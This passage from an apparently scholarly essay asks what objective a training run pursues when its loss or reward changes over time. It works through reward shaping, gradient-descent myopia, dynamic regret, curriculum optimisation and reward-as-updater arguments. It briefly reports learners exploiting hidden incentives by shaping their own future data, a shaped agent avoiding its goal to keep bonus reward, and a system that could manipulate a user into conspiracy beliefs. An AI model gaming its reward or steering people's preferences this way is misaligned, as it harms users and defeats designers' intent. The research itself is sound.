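The added reward for a new lever is always 0.9 higher than for an old one, even after the first ten levers, when both are negative. Once the learner has tried all 100 levers, every pull gets an added reward of −10. The right lever then gives 0 in total and every other lever gives −10, so the gap between them is still 10, as it would be without the added reward. The added reward now shifts all the values by −100, which doesn't change their ranking.

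The discounted sum of these bonuses over the whole history is zero whatever the learner does, because the potential starts at zero. Later negative bonuses cancel the early positive ones. A learner that planned perfectly over its whole lifetime would therefore ignore them, and they help only learners that give too much weight to the current reward. If the winning lever gave a reward of only 0.5, a learner that considered only the next reward would leave it to try every remaining lever, then return to it for good.

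The experiment used DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the value of each action and explores by sometimes choosing at random. Over 32 seeds, the learner with the added reward tried more levers on average than the one without it and converged to pulling the right lever. With a bonus of ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, the learner kept switching between the right lever and others. With natural logarithms, a learner that always pulls the right lever earns 10 per pull and no bonus, while one that cycles through ten different levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 per pull and a bonus of 23. The learner can keep earning the entropy bonus because it depends only on recent pulls, but it can try each lever for the first time only once.

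Mountain Car is closer to the tasks that people use to compare algorithms. A weak car must first climb the slope behind it to gather enough speed to reach a flag on the opposite slope. Each time step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained the car with PPO under three added rewards, with ten seeds each:

| Added reward | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | Greater distances early on, but the final policy avoids the flag |
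| The same distance as an ordinary potential | Best policy preserved, no help with learning |
| Greatest distance so far in training, smoothed, as a potential on the history | Reaches the flag sooner and goes on doing so |

They multiplied the plain distance reward by 4, so a car that averages more than 0.25 from the bottom gains by continuing and loses by reaching the flag. They point out that this failure depends on the multiplier, whereas the history potential is safe at any scale. The ordinary potential may have failed to help because the car has to roll back down to gain speed and is penalized each time. A record distance can't fall, so the history potential imposes no such penalty. Both the lever and car experiments suit the theory well because the experimenters knew in advance which kind of progress mattered.

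### The clock objection

If the counts can be part of the state, so can the training step. Any schedule then becomes a fixed function of a larger state that includes a clock, even the linear decay of an entropy coefficient, which didn't correspond to any fixed problem before. A run that rewards a policy for winning chess games for one month and for losing them the next also has a single objective, which is to win during the first month on the clock and lose afterwards. The odd and even steps of Creus Castanyer and colleagues are already a clock with two readings. Because every possible run can be redescribed this way, the redescription can't distinguish runs that have one objective from runs that don't. The unbounded potential had the same defect, since it would have made every bonus count as harmless.

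One can reply that the enlarged objective can be used to predict how some learners behave. Suppose a learner acts for 200 steps. For the first 100, place A gives a reward of 1 per step and place B gives 0.9. For the last 100, B gives 10 and A gives nothing. Moving between them takes 20 steps, with no reward on the way. A learner that maximises total reward starts at B and collects 1,090. One that always follows the current reward starts at A, moves only after the change, and collects 900. If a run behaves like the first learner, the single objective explains why it gives up reward now for a reward that isn't yet in force, which the separate rewards don't explain.

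A learner can do this in two ways. It can calculate how its own future learning will change what it does, like the caterpillar that visits the bush. Or it can receive the added state, such as the counts, and learn from experience what usually follows. The second way works best with counts that restart every episode, because the policy then meets low counts thousands of times and can learn that a corridor of unvisited rooms is worth a detour. A count that runs through the whole of training, or the number of the training step, never returns to an earlier value. The learner passes step 5,000 only once, so to act well there it depends on whatever its network can carry over from other steps.

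Most training runs do neither. Lidayan and colleagues model ordinary algorithms, including policy gradient methods, as choosing at each step the policy that would be best if their current estimates never changed. For the caterpillar, such an algorithm compares staying on the weed, worth 420, with moving to the bush and staying there whatever it finds, worth 280. The plan worth 600 requires changing policy after the first bite, so it isn't among the options, and the caterpillar never leaves the weed. The model simplifies by assuming that the algorithm fully optimises its policy between actions. But the gradient these methods follow also measures only how the current policy performs under the current reward, with no term for what later updates will do.

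In the bandit experiment, by contrast, the outer process scores the network on whole games of ten pulls, so the network can learn to use an early pull to find out which arm is better. Training therefore directly raises the network's return over a whole learning history, but that history is one game. The outer run trains the network over many games, and no process above it scores that run's history in the same way.

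The whole-history description is even harder to apply to algorithms that learn from stored experience. These algorithms may recompute the added reward of an old transition, using the latest potential for both the state it left and the state it reached. Each recomputation gives the learner another ordinary problem with a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma describes this as solving "a sequence of distinct static-PBRS problems", where PBRS is potential-based reward shaping. Each problem has the same best policies as the task, but the values the network has to learn change whenever the potential does.

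## The view that the run pursues a sequence of objectives

A learner that recomputes its added rewards from stored experience solves a series of different problems in one run. The sequence view describes every run with a changing loss this way. The run's objective is to lower the current loss, so the objective changes when the schedule replaces that loss. The final loss sets the objective only for the last stage. For example, a run that trains with an entropy bonus for 9,000 steps and without it for 1,000 pursues reward plus entropy in the first stage and reward alone in the second.

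No author seems to set out this view in full. It amounts to accepting the local test for a run's objective. The arguments for it come from the mathematics of gradient descent, an economic theory of shifting priorities, and the study of online learning.

### Short-sighted training

The main argument is that a training step depends only on the current loss. Suppose the gradient of $L_t$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters move. If the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/\beta$, one step lowers the loss by at least

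$$L_t(\theta_t) - L_t(\theta_{t+1}) \;\ge\; \eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\Big)\,\|\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\|^2$$

This formula doesn't include the next loss, so the step would be the same whatever came next. Small batches of data or too high a learning rate can make a step raise the loss, but such increases are not chosen to benefit a later stage.

Suppose a run has one parameter $x$, which starts at −1, and a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is $(x-1)^2$ for the first ten steps and $(x+1)^2$ for the next ten. The second loss is already at its minimum of zero at the starting point, but the first ten steps move $x$ to 0.79. The next ten bring it back only to −0.81, where the loss is 0.037.

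Short-sightedness alone doesn't prove the view, because a run with a fixed loss is just as short-sighted. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) compares learning-rate schedules for such runs. A schedule that minimises the loss one step ahead cuts the learning rate drastically. The best schedule keeps the rate high, makes steady progress in the directions where the loss curves gently, and eventually reaches a far lower loss. Since the loss function is fixed, the greedy schedule gives no reason to say that the run had a different objective at each step.

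The difference lies in how the steps add up. For any run of $T$ steps,

$$L_T(\theta_T)-L_0(\theta_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[L_t(\theta_{t+1})-L_t(\theta_t)\big]+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[L_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1})-L_t(\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The first sum is the effect of the training steps, and the second is the effect of changing the loss while the parameters stay the same. With a fixed loss the second sum is zero, so every step's reduction adds to the total reduction in that loss. In the example, the first stage lowers the loss from 4 to 0.05, the switch raises it to 3.19, and the second stage lowers it to 0.04. The switch cancelled most of the first stage's reduction, and the updates in that stage were computed without accounting for this increase.

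In reinforcement learning, a policy can still give up a reward now for a larger one later in the same episode, because the expected sum of rewards includes both. But as in the caterpillar example, the training steps don't account for later updates.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners accept a worse loss now for a better one later. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is always zero at the next step. If both variances are otherwise 1, always predicting zero gives an expected loss of 2 per step, while always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number and zero for the other gives about 1.25 from the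 second step on. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent passed the test because it did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, meaning that the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

Adding population-based training as an outer loop changed the result, and learners often failed the test. This method runs several learners side by side, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals, and then randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Because it selects learners by their loss at the end of an interval, it favours those whose earlier predictions made the later ones easy.

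In a second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self and received credit only for the current round, so the short-sighted choice was always to defect. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed one of these tests even without an outer loop. An objective that covers only the present therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, and the argument is safest for plain gradient descent.

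The learners in these tests could change their own later data, as learners also do under a history-driven schedule. Under a clock-driven schedule, the next loss comes whatever the learner does, so a far-sighted learner could prepare for it only through the parameter values it has reached when the loss changes.

### Strotz's spendthrift

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) presents an economic model of a person whose priorities shift over time. The person divides a fixed stock of goods over a period and may revise the plan at any time. The weight the person gives to a future date depends on how far away it is.

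Suppose a person gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.5 and the day after 0.4, and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption. The best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so they plan to split 190 units into 100, 50 and 40. When the second day arrives, it has a weight of 1 and the third day 0.5, so they split the remaining 90 units into 60 and 30 instead of the planned 50 and 40, even though everything turned out as expected.

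Strotz proved that a person who replans each day keeps to the original plan only if the weights on successive days fall by a constant factor. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the person divides a stock of 175 into 100, 50 and 25, and the next day's calculation again gives 50 and 25.

Strotz calls a person who doesn't recognise the conflict between plans a spendthrift. Someone who does recognise it can bind their future conduct, for example by joining a savings scheme, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Plain gradient descent does neither. It also has no plan for the whole period, whereas the spendthrift has one but is wrong about what will happen. Developers can bind the run themselves, for instance by adding a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the one from an earlier stage.

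Strotz also asked whose preferences should count when a person's priorities change, and thought the question might have no answer. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he wrote, comparing the problem to weighing one person's satisfaction against another's. The comparison fits the sequence view because it gives the last set of priorities no authority over the earlier ones.

His practical advice, however, favoured some viewpoints. He trusted people to decide how to divide their consumption among dates at least a couple of years away, when no immediate pleasure was at stake. Someone who defends the final loss as the real objective could likewise say that developers have reasons to care about it more than about the earlier losses.

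### A loss with two wells

A small example shows how much an abandoned loss can matter. Let

$$L_h(x) = (x^2-1)^2 + h\,x$$

With $h=0$, the curve has two equally deep wells, at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and a hump between them. A positive $h$ tilts the curve so that the left well is deeper, and a negative $h$ makes the right one deeper. The slope is zero where

$$4x(1-x^2) = h$$

For positive $x$, the left side has a maximum of $8/(3\sqrt3)\approx 1.54$, at $x\approx 0.58$. If $h$ exceeds 1.54, the curve therefore has no flat point on the right, and the right well has disappeared. By symmetry, the left well disappears when $h$ is below −1.54. A fold like this can interrupt a continuation method.

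Two runs that both end with $h=0.1$ can finish at different minima. One begins with $h=2$, which leaves a single minimum at $x\approx-1.19$, and the other with $h=-2$, which leaves a single minimum at $x\approx1.19$. Each run settles at its minimum before $h$ changes to 0.1. The first then moves to $x\approx-1.01$, where the loss is about −0.10. The second moves to $x\approx0.99$, where the loss is about +0.10, and stays there. To reach the lower minimum, it would have to cross the hump near $x=0.025$, where the loss is about 1.00, and small gradient steps never increase the loss.

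The strength of the early tilt determines whether it can override the starting point:

| Early value of $h$ | Final $x$ if the run starts at −1 | Final $x$ if the run starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 1 | −1.01 | 0.99 |
| −1 | −1.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At $h=1$ or $h=-1$, both wells exist, and the run stays in the one where it started. At $h=2$ or $h=-2$, only one well exists, and a long enough early stage moves every run into it. The final loss is the same in all eight cases.

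A run that starts at $x=0$ with $h=-2$ moves right, even though the final loss slopes gently down to the left there. Only the loss in use at that time explains this direction. A run that started at the same point and used $h=0.1$ throughout would move left and reach the better well. A defender of the final-objective view can say that the runs ending at 0.99 pursued the final loss and got stuck, but this doesn't explain the move to the right.

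The defender can also treat the early stage as an elaborate way of choosing a starting point for the last stage. The lecture notes *Using gradient descent methods, limitations* point out that even when the loss doesn't change, gradient descent can reach different local minima from different starting points. This is a fair description of the last stage, but it doesn't explain what the run was pursuing before then. Experiments would also have to show whether local minima hold large networks in the same way.

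### Scoring a moving target

Online learning is the study of algorithms that act in rounds while the loss may keep changing. In round $t$, the algorithm chooses a point $x_t$, then observes a loss function $f_t$ and pays $f_t(x_t)$. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of a series of comparison points $u_t$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(u_t)\big]$$

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls regret static if the comparison point stays fixed and dynamic if it can change. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) separates two versions of dynamic regret. One allows any sequence of comparison points, and the other uses the minimiser of each round's loss.

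Suppose the loss is $(x-1)^2$ for 100 rounds and $(x+1)^2$ for the next 100, and gradient descent starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The total loss over the 200 rounds is about 14, most of it just after the switch.

| Comparison points | Their total loss | Regret of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout, the best fixed point | 200 | −186 |
| −1 throughout, the final minimum | 400 | −386 |
| 1 until the switch, then −1 | 0 | 14 |

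The run scores far better than any fixed point and nearly as well as a sequence that moves at exactly the right moment. Based on this score, the natural guess is that the run's target is the sequence.

How closely an algorithm can follow a moving target depends on the path length, the total distance that the target travels. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) sets out a standard guarantee for gradient descent on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and so have no separate wells:

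$$R_T \;\le\; \frac{5D^2}{2\eta}\,P + \frac{\eta\,T G^2}{2}, \qquad P = 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|u_{t+1}-u_t\|$$

Here $D \geq 1$ is the width of the region that the algorithm may use, and $G$ is the steepest slope of any loss. A larger learning rate shrinks the first term, because the algorithm follows the target faster, but increases the second. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound is $DG\sqrt{5PT}$.

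For the losses in the example, on the interval from −1 to 1, $D$ is 2 and $G$ is 4. Over 10,000 rounds, the average regret per round is at most 0.18 if the target stays still and at most 0.31 if it jumps once from one end of the interval to the other. If the target jumps in every round, the bound is about 25, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 4. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) notes that no algorithm can, in general, make dynamic regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

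If the losses change slowly enough, a run can come close to the minimum of each, and it then pursues the sequence under both the terminal test and the local one. If they change quickly, the run follows each gradient without getting near any of the minima, so it pursues the sequence only under the local test. The earlier annealing calculation was a mild case of this, because the log-odds stayed at about half their optimal value for the current loss.

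The guarantee also fails for the loss with two wells, which isn't convex. A run stuck in the right well has a loss 0.2 higher per round than a comparison point in the left one. After 10,000 rounds this adds up to a regret of 2,000, although the target moved only once, by about 2.2.

Dynamic regret gives the sequence view a precise measure, but the researcher chooses the comparison points. It also counts every round equally, while developers usually keep only the final model and accept a high loss along the way. For linear losses, *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) shows that a problem with a moving comparison point is equivalent to one with a fixed comparison point in a larger space. Roughly, the fixed comparison point is one long vector that lists the comparison points for all the rounds. This redescription is open to the same objection as adding a clock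 to the state.

### Judging by the first, last or current reward

The choice of standard matters even more when the rewards disagree strongly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, partly because of what the systems do. The analogy to training runs is loose, because a person's earlier preferences may have a moral claim on us and a loss used at step 500 does not.

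Their model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It is like an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the reward for an action depends on the person's cognitive state, meaning everything about the person that affects how they judge the action. The system's actions can change that state.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

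Consider two policies over ten steps, both starting with Bob in his natural state:

| Reward function used to judge every step | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial one | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's final one | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob's current one at each step | 100 | 800 |

Leaving Bob alone scores higher under the initial reward, while showing him conspiracy theories scores higher under the final or current reward, although each policy takes the same actions in every row. With only two steps, showing him conspiracy theories still scores higher under the final reward, by 200 to 20, but leaving him alone scores higher under the current reward, by 20 to 0.

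A person's initial reward isn't always the right standard, though it seems right in Bob's case. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet. His initial reward favours encouraging him, but once he is a poet he dislikes being one and rates every further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable option.

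The formal structure may not be enough to choose between them. The paper describes a tired woman, Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges when she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has energy. The states, rewards and transitions match Bob's exactly, yet many people would judge Bob's case by what he wants in his first state and Diana's by what she wants in her second.

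If this carries over to training, a list of the losses in the order they were used won't show which of them should count as the run's objective. The two-well example has a similar reversal. The point 0.99 is better than −1.01 by about 4 under the loss with $h=-2$, but worse by 0.2 under the loss with $h=0.1$.

Gradient training is closest to what Carroll and colleagues call the myopic standard, which judges each action by the current reward and ignores everything after it. A myopic system leaves Bob alone if he is in his natural state and keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he is a conspiracy theorist. Bob therefore stays in whichever state he starts in, much as the run with two wells stays on whichever side it is on.

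Bob's case differs importantly from a clock-driven schedule, because the system's actions change Bob's reward, while a policy can't change a loss that a developer has fixed in advance. It is more like a history-driven schedule, in which the policy's behaviour partly determines its later rewards.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, once someone has chosen a standard, one can rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward. The construction puts the whole history into the state and gives a reward only at the end, equal to the standard's score for that history. They stress that this doesn't help choose the standard.

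### How many objectives a schedule contains

Decaying an entropy coefficient linearly over 10,000 steps produces 10,000 different losses. Counting each as a separate objective is consistent but not very informative, because neighbouring losses have almost the same best policy. The sequence view therefore needs a rule for when a change of loss counts as a change of objective.

One rule is to count the things that the loss rewards and to treat their weights as a separate matter. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, built an algorithm in this way. The usual method adds an exploration bonus to the task reward and learns one value estimate for the total. They object that this estimate chases a target that keeps changing as the bonus falls, and that old bonuses persist in it, so the agent may go on exploring for too long. Their algorithm instead learns a value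 $Q$ for the task and a value $U$ for exploration, and the policy balances the two:

$$D(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \kappa\,U(s,a)$$

Suppose one action has a task value of 1 and an exploration value of 0, and another has 0 and 2. With $\kappa=1$, the second action is better, by 2 to 1. Once $\kappa$ falls below 0.5, the first is better. This change needs no further training because neither estimate includes $\kappa$, and developers can turn exploration off at any time by setting $\kappa$ to zero.

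On this description, the run has two objectives throughout, and the balance between them changes. That seems a better account of a falling bonus than thousands of successive objectives. But it doesn't fit a curriculum that moves from one task to another, because a task may disappear from the loss altogether. Any rule of this kind also depends on how someone chooses to divide the loss into parts.

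Another rule counts a new objective only when a change in the loss moves the best policy a long way. In the earlier choice between two rewards, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would count, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 would not. This rule ignores small adjustments to the weights, but someone still has to choose a threshold for how far the best policy must move.

### Steps in a plan

People often pursue several aims in turn to reach one end. Someone who wants to sail to an island may first earn money, then buy wood, then build a boat. Their immediate aim changes twice, but they want to reach the island throughout. A defender of the final-objective view can say the same of a curriculum that starts with pawns and finishes with chess.

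To answer this, a defender of the sequence view has to show how a training run differs from the boat builder. One plausible difference is that the builder's end controls the steps taken towards it, so they stop buying wood if a neighbour offers them a boat. The run that started at $x=-1$ was already at the minimum of its second loss, yet it spent its first ten steps moving away. Under a clock-driven schedule, replacing the second loss with any other would leave those ten steps unchanged.

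The difference is less clear for schedules that respond to the learner. A curriculum that moves to the next task as soon as the learner has mastered the current one skips stages that have become unnecessary, as a sensible planner would. But the skipping rule is part of the schedule, and the gradient steps within each task still depend only on that task.

The view also needs evidence that a stage's loss does more than set the direction of each step, and the robustness test can provide it. While $h$ is 2, the loss has one minimum, at −1.19, so a run pushed to any other point returns there if the stage lasts long enough. This is good reason to say the run pursues that minimum during the stage. The test doesn't provide the same evidence if the stage lasts only five steps or the coefficient changes before the run can recover.

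How the developers found the schedule also matters. Suppose they try early values of 2 and −2 and keep 2 because it gives the lower final loss. The kept run then includes that early stage because of its effect on the final loss, which is roughly what makes something a step in a plan. Population-based training makes similar selections automatically.

Yet each gradient step in the kept run, like those in the discarded one, is computed without regard to later losses. A supporter of the sequence view can therefore attribute the plan to the developers, or to the outer process, and still claim that the run itself pursues one loss after another. But the developers supplied the individual losses as well as their order. If that is a reason to deny that the plan is the run's own, it may also be a reason to deny that each objective is.

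## The views that the run has no objective of its own

On the outer view, the objective belongs to whatever chose the schedule of losses, whether a person, an equation or a second algorithm. A developer who supplies every loss and decides their order may seem more likely to have an aim than the run that follows them. On the tool view, a loss is a device that produces updates and does not stand for a goal.

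The outer view has to be reconstructed from work on choosing schedules and rewards. The AI researcher Alex Turner advocates the tool view, but he writes about rewards in general and hardly mentions schedules.

### Solving for the schedule

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time to meet a goal, such as getting a rocket into orbit on the least fuel. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) applies it to training. The system is the learner, the controls are the settings that a schedule changes, and the aim is the lowest error at the end of the run. Large networks have too many parameters for this method, so the paper studies small model networks with very long inputs. A handful of averages, such as how closely the network's weights line up with the correct ones, then follow exact equations.

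If $Q$ stands for those averages, $u$ for the settings and $s$ for running time, training obeys $dQ/ds = f(Q,u)$. Pontryagin's principle, which dates from the 1950s, gives conditions that the best schedule has to meet. It attaches a sensitivity $p$ to each average, which is the rate at which the final error would change if that average were slightly higher at time $s$. At the end of the run, $p$ is simply the slope of the final error. Its earlier values come from working backwards:

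$$\frac{dp}{ds} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q}\Big)^{\top} p$$

At each moment, the best setting minimizes $p\cdot f(Q,u)$. The averages run forwards from the start and the sensitivities backwards from the end, and a solution has to satisfy both at once.

A run with one parameter illustrates the principle. Let the loss be $(x-u)^2/2$, so that $dx/ds = u-x$, and let the developer set $u$ anywhere between −1 and 1 at any time. The run starts at $x=0$, lasts one unit of time and should end as near 0.9 as possible. Training on the loss with its minimum at 0.9 takes it only to 0.57. The sensitivity is negative throughout, because a higher $x$ at any time would reduce the final error, so the best schedule keeps $u$ at its upper limit of 1. The run then ends at 0.63. The loss with its minimum at 1 gets the run closer to 0.9 in the time available, even though the developer does not want $x=1$.

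In Mignacco and Mori's curriculum example, a student network learns to classify inputs with no indication of which half of each input determines the correct label. The other half is irrelevant, and is zero in easy examples and random in hard ones. Each run uses equal numbers of easy and hard examples, so the schedule can change only their order. The criterion is the final error rate on an equal mixture of the two.

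A good student needs weights that line up with the correct ones on the relevant half and small weights on the irrelevant half. Starting with hard examples helps more with alignment, while starting with easy ones helps more to keep the irrelevant weights small. With a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the best order was easy, hard, easy. With a strong penalty on large weights, hard-to-easy was best, because the penalty shrank the irrelevant weights by itself.

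When Mignacco and Mori optimised the learning rate together with the order of examples, the answer changed again, and easy-to-hard was best at every setting they considered. The final error was substantially lower than with any constant learning rate. The best learning rate rose at first, declined gradually and dropped sharply at the switch to hard examples.

These results support the outer view, because the criterion was the same each time. On the final-objective view, the objective of a hard-to-easy run is accuracy on easy examples, because its last loss includes only those, yet hard examples make up half of the criterion. On the sequence view, runs with the three best schedules have three different lists of objectives, although all three schedules serve the same purpose.

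Training on the criterion itself can even give a worse result on that criterion. Mignacco and Mori also study denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to remove noise from their input, and test them at one fixed noise level. On artificial data, the best schedule usually lowered the noise at first and raised it moderately near the end, and its error was roughly 10 to 30% lower than that of training at the test level throughout. On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, the best schedule had the opposite shape and the improvement reached 40%.

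The method needs equations that describe the learner, and nobody has them for large models. Mignacco and Mori also tested the easy-hard-easy order on a convolutional network that classified small, cluttered photographs, and it again beat both the easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders. This is some evidence that the pattern carries over to models without such equations.

### Cooling at the learner's pace

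The temperature schedule in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* also solves an outer problem, but it minimises a quantity other than the final error. The idea comes from physics. If a piston compresses a gas infinitely slowly, the work required depends only on the start and end states. At any higher speed, the gas lags behind the piston, and the compression requires extra work. A policy lags similarly when the temperature falls, because it is still adapted to the old loss.

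Let $b=1/\alpha$ be the inverse temperature, which rises as the run cools. For slow changes, the excess work is approximately

$$W = \int \zeta(b)\Big(\frac{db}{dt}\Big)^2 dt, \qquad \zeta = \sum_{k\ge 0}\mathrm{Cov}(r_0, r_k)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps after $r_0$. The friction $\zeta$ is large when rewards vary a lot and when high or low rewards persist for many steps. For a given total time, the excess work is lowest when $\sqrt{\zeta}\,db/dt$ stays constant, so the temperature should fall slowly where friction is high.

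Suppose $b$ has to go from 1 to 3 in three units of time, and friction is 4 up to $b=2$ and 1 after that. The integral of friction times squared speed over time is 3.33 for a straight line and 3 for the best schedule, which spends two units of time going from 1 to 2 and one going from 2 to 3. Developers often use straight-line schedules because they are simple, but they are best only when the friction is constant.

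The method, MEW, estimates the friction from the last 5,000 stored steps. The test used Humanoid and a variant of soft actor-critic that maximises average reward per step. Over five runs, MEW outperformed soft actor-critic's usual rule, which adjusts the temperature to meet an entropy target. The usual rule cut the temperature quickly and later had to raise it again, while MEW lowered it steadily and behaved more consistently from run to run.

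These results come from one environment and appear as curves without final scores. The published formula and the pseudocode also disagree, because only the pseudocode divides each increase in $b$ by $b$. This division alone slows the rise in $b$ to a quarter of its initial speed by the time the temperature has fallen from 0.2 to 0.05. Performance was similar for speed settings between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$, which makes MEW easy to tune but hard to attribute its performance to the exact shape of the schedule.

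The theory assumes that the temperature changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best one for the current loss. Such a run also pursues the sequence of losses, so the outer view adds an objective without replacing the others. It is also odd to attribute this added objective to anyone, because developers want a body that walks, and low excess work is useful to them only if it leads to one.

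### Rewards that serve another criterion

An outer criterion can choose the reward as well as its timing. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto distinguish the reward that an agent learns from and the criterion by which its designer judges it, which they call fitness. For a learner $A$, the best reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim (A(r),\,M)}\big[F(h)\big]$$

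where $M$ is an environment drawn from those the agent might face, $h$ is the history that the learner produces there when it receives reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. Like the Bayes-adaptive treatment of exploration bonuses, this scores everything that happens during learning, but it searches over reward functions for a given learner.

In one of their simulations, an animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness depended only on eating. Animals had higher fitness when their reward also favoured not being thirsty, so the best reward was different from the fitness measure.

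The difference comes from the learner's limits. Suppose an animal can eat stale food at any time, which adds 1 to its fitness. It can also drink, which adds nothing but lets it eat fresh food next, which adds 3. Over two steps, drinking first adds 3 and eating stale food twice adds 2. If reward equals fitness, an animal that considers only its next reward never drinks. If drinking earns an added reward of 2, the same animal drinks and then eats the fresh food. An animal that plans two steps ahead does this without the added reward.

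The added reward has to be the right size. If the reward for drinking is 4, the short-sighted animal drinks at every step and has a fitness of zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they consider a means to it. An agent trained on such a reward may pursue the means at the expense of the end.

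Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used an outer criterion on a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). Their agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams in a maze try to carry off each other's flag. A beginner can learn very little from a win or loss at the end of a match, so each agent learned from its own internal reward, a weighted sum of game events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.

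Thirty agents trained together. Each agent's network followed the gradient of its internal reward, while population-based training evaluated the agents by whether they won. It also copied and randomly altered their settings, including the reward weights. The final agents had an Elo rating of about 1,600, compared with about 1,300 for strong human players.

At any given step, the local test identifies an agent's internal reward as its objective, even if a larger weight on tagging opponents would make it lose more matches. The robustness test gives more support to winning as the objective. Selection would tend to remove a change to a reward weight that lost matches, but it would tolerate one that had no effect on winning. This is an inference from the method, and it applies to the population. A single agent's run can't correct its own reward weights, and it may end abruptly when the agent copies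 a rival's network.

### Schedules that nobody optimised

Even when a curriculum is chosen by explicit search, the final task is not itself the outer objective. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti, 2019) holds the final task fixed and scores curricula by four measures: the reward in the first few episodes of the final task, the total shortfall from a target while learning it, the performance of the best policy found, and the number of actions needed to reach a set level of performance.

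One study tested every possible curriculum up to a maximum length in two small games, between 5,221 and 18,730 per experiment, and ran each one ten times. Curricula that did well on one measure often did badly on the others. In a grid with pits, fires and a treasure, the best of 13,700 curricula led to a policy that scored 68.5, while training only on the final task led to −50, the score for using up all 50 moves. In a block-stacking puzzle, training eventually led to the best policy with any curriculum or none, but in one experiment the best curriculum cut the actions needed to reach a set level of performance from 4,986 to 3,828.

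Two developers with the same final task can therefore have good reasons to choose different curricula, and the measure each of them used can't be identified from the final loss and may not be identifiable from the schedule. For example, in the one-parameter run that should end near 0.9, keeping $u$ at 1 is the best schedule for every target from 0.63 upwards.

Most schedules don't come from a search like this. Mignacco and Mori describe existing solutions as largely found by trial and error, often without a principled check that they are optimal. Suppose a developer who wants a good final policy copies a linear entropy decay from an earlier project and never tries another schedule. They would probably have copied the same schedule if they had wanted fast early learning, so their goal had no effect on the choice.

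For any schedule, one can construct a criterion that it optimises, so doing this for the copied schedule, for example by scoring a straight line 1 and anything else 0, is as uninformative as adding a clock to the state. A more useful test is whether a different criterion would have produced a different schedule. It would have for a schedule derived from Pontryagin's principle and for the reward weights in Capture the Flag, and to some extent for a developer who tries five decay rates and keeps the best. It would not have for the copied decay, so the only objective left on the outer view is whatever the developer hopes the run will achieve.

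### Reward as a source of updates

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal above all else. He also argues, more importantly for changing losses, that a reward's function is to change the network, and that it shouldn't be read as a statement of how good an outcome is. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

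In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Nothing in this process requires the robot to think about the button. Turner adds that a loss signal works the same way, by reshaping the network's computations.

A calculation supports the distinction between updates and statements of value. In the two-action choice, compare a reward scheme that gives 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one with a scheme that gives 0 and −1. Both make the good action better by exactly 1. Let $p$ be the probability of the good action and $\eta$ the learning rate. After each choice, a basic policy gradient method changes the log-odds of the good action by

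$$\eta R(1-p)\ \text{ if it chose the good action}, \qquad -\eta R\,p\ \text{ if it chose the bad one}$$

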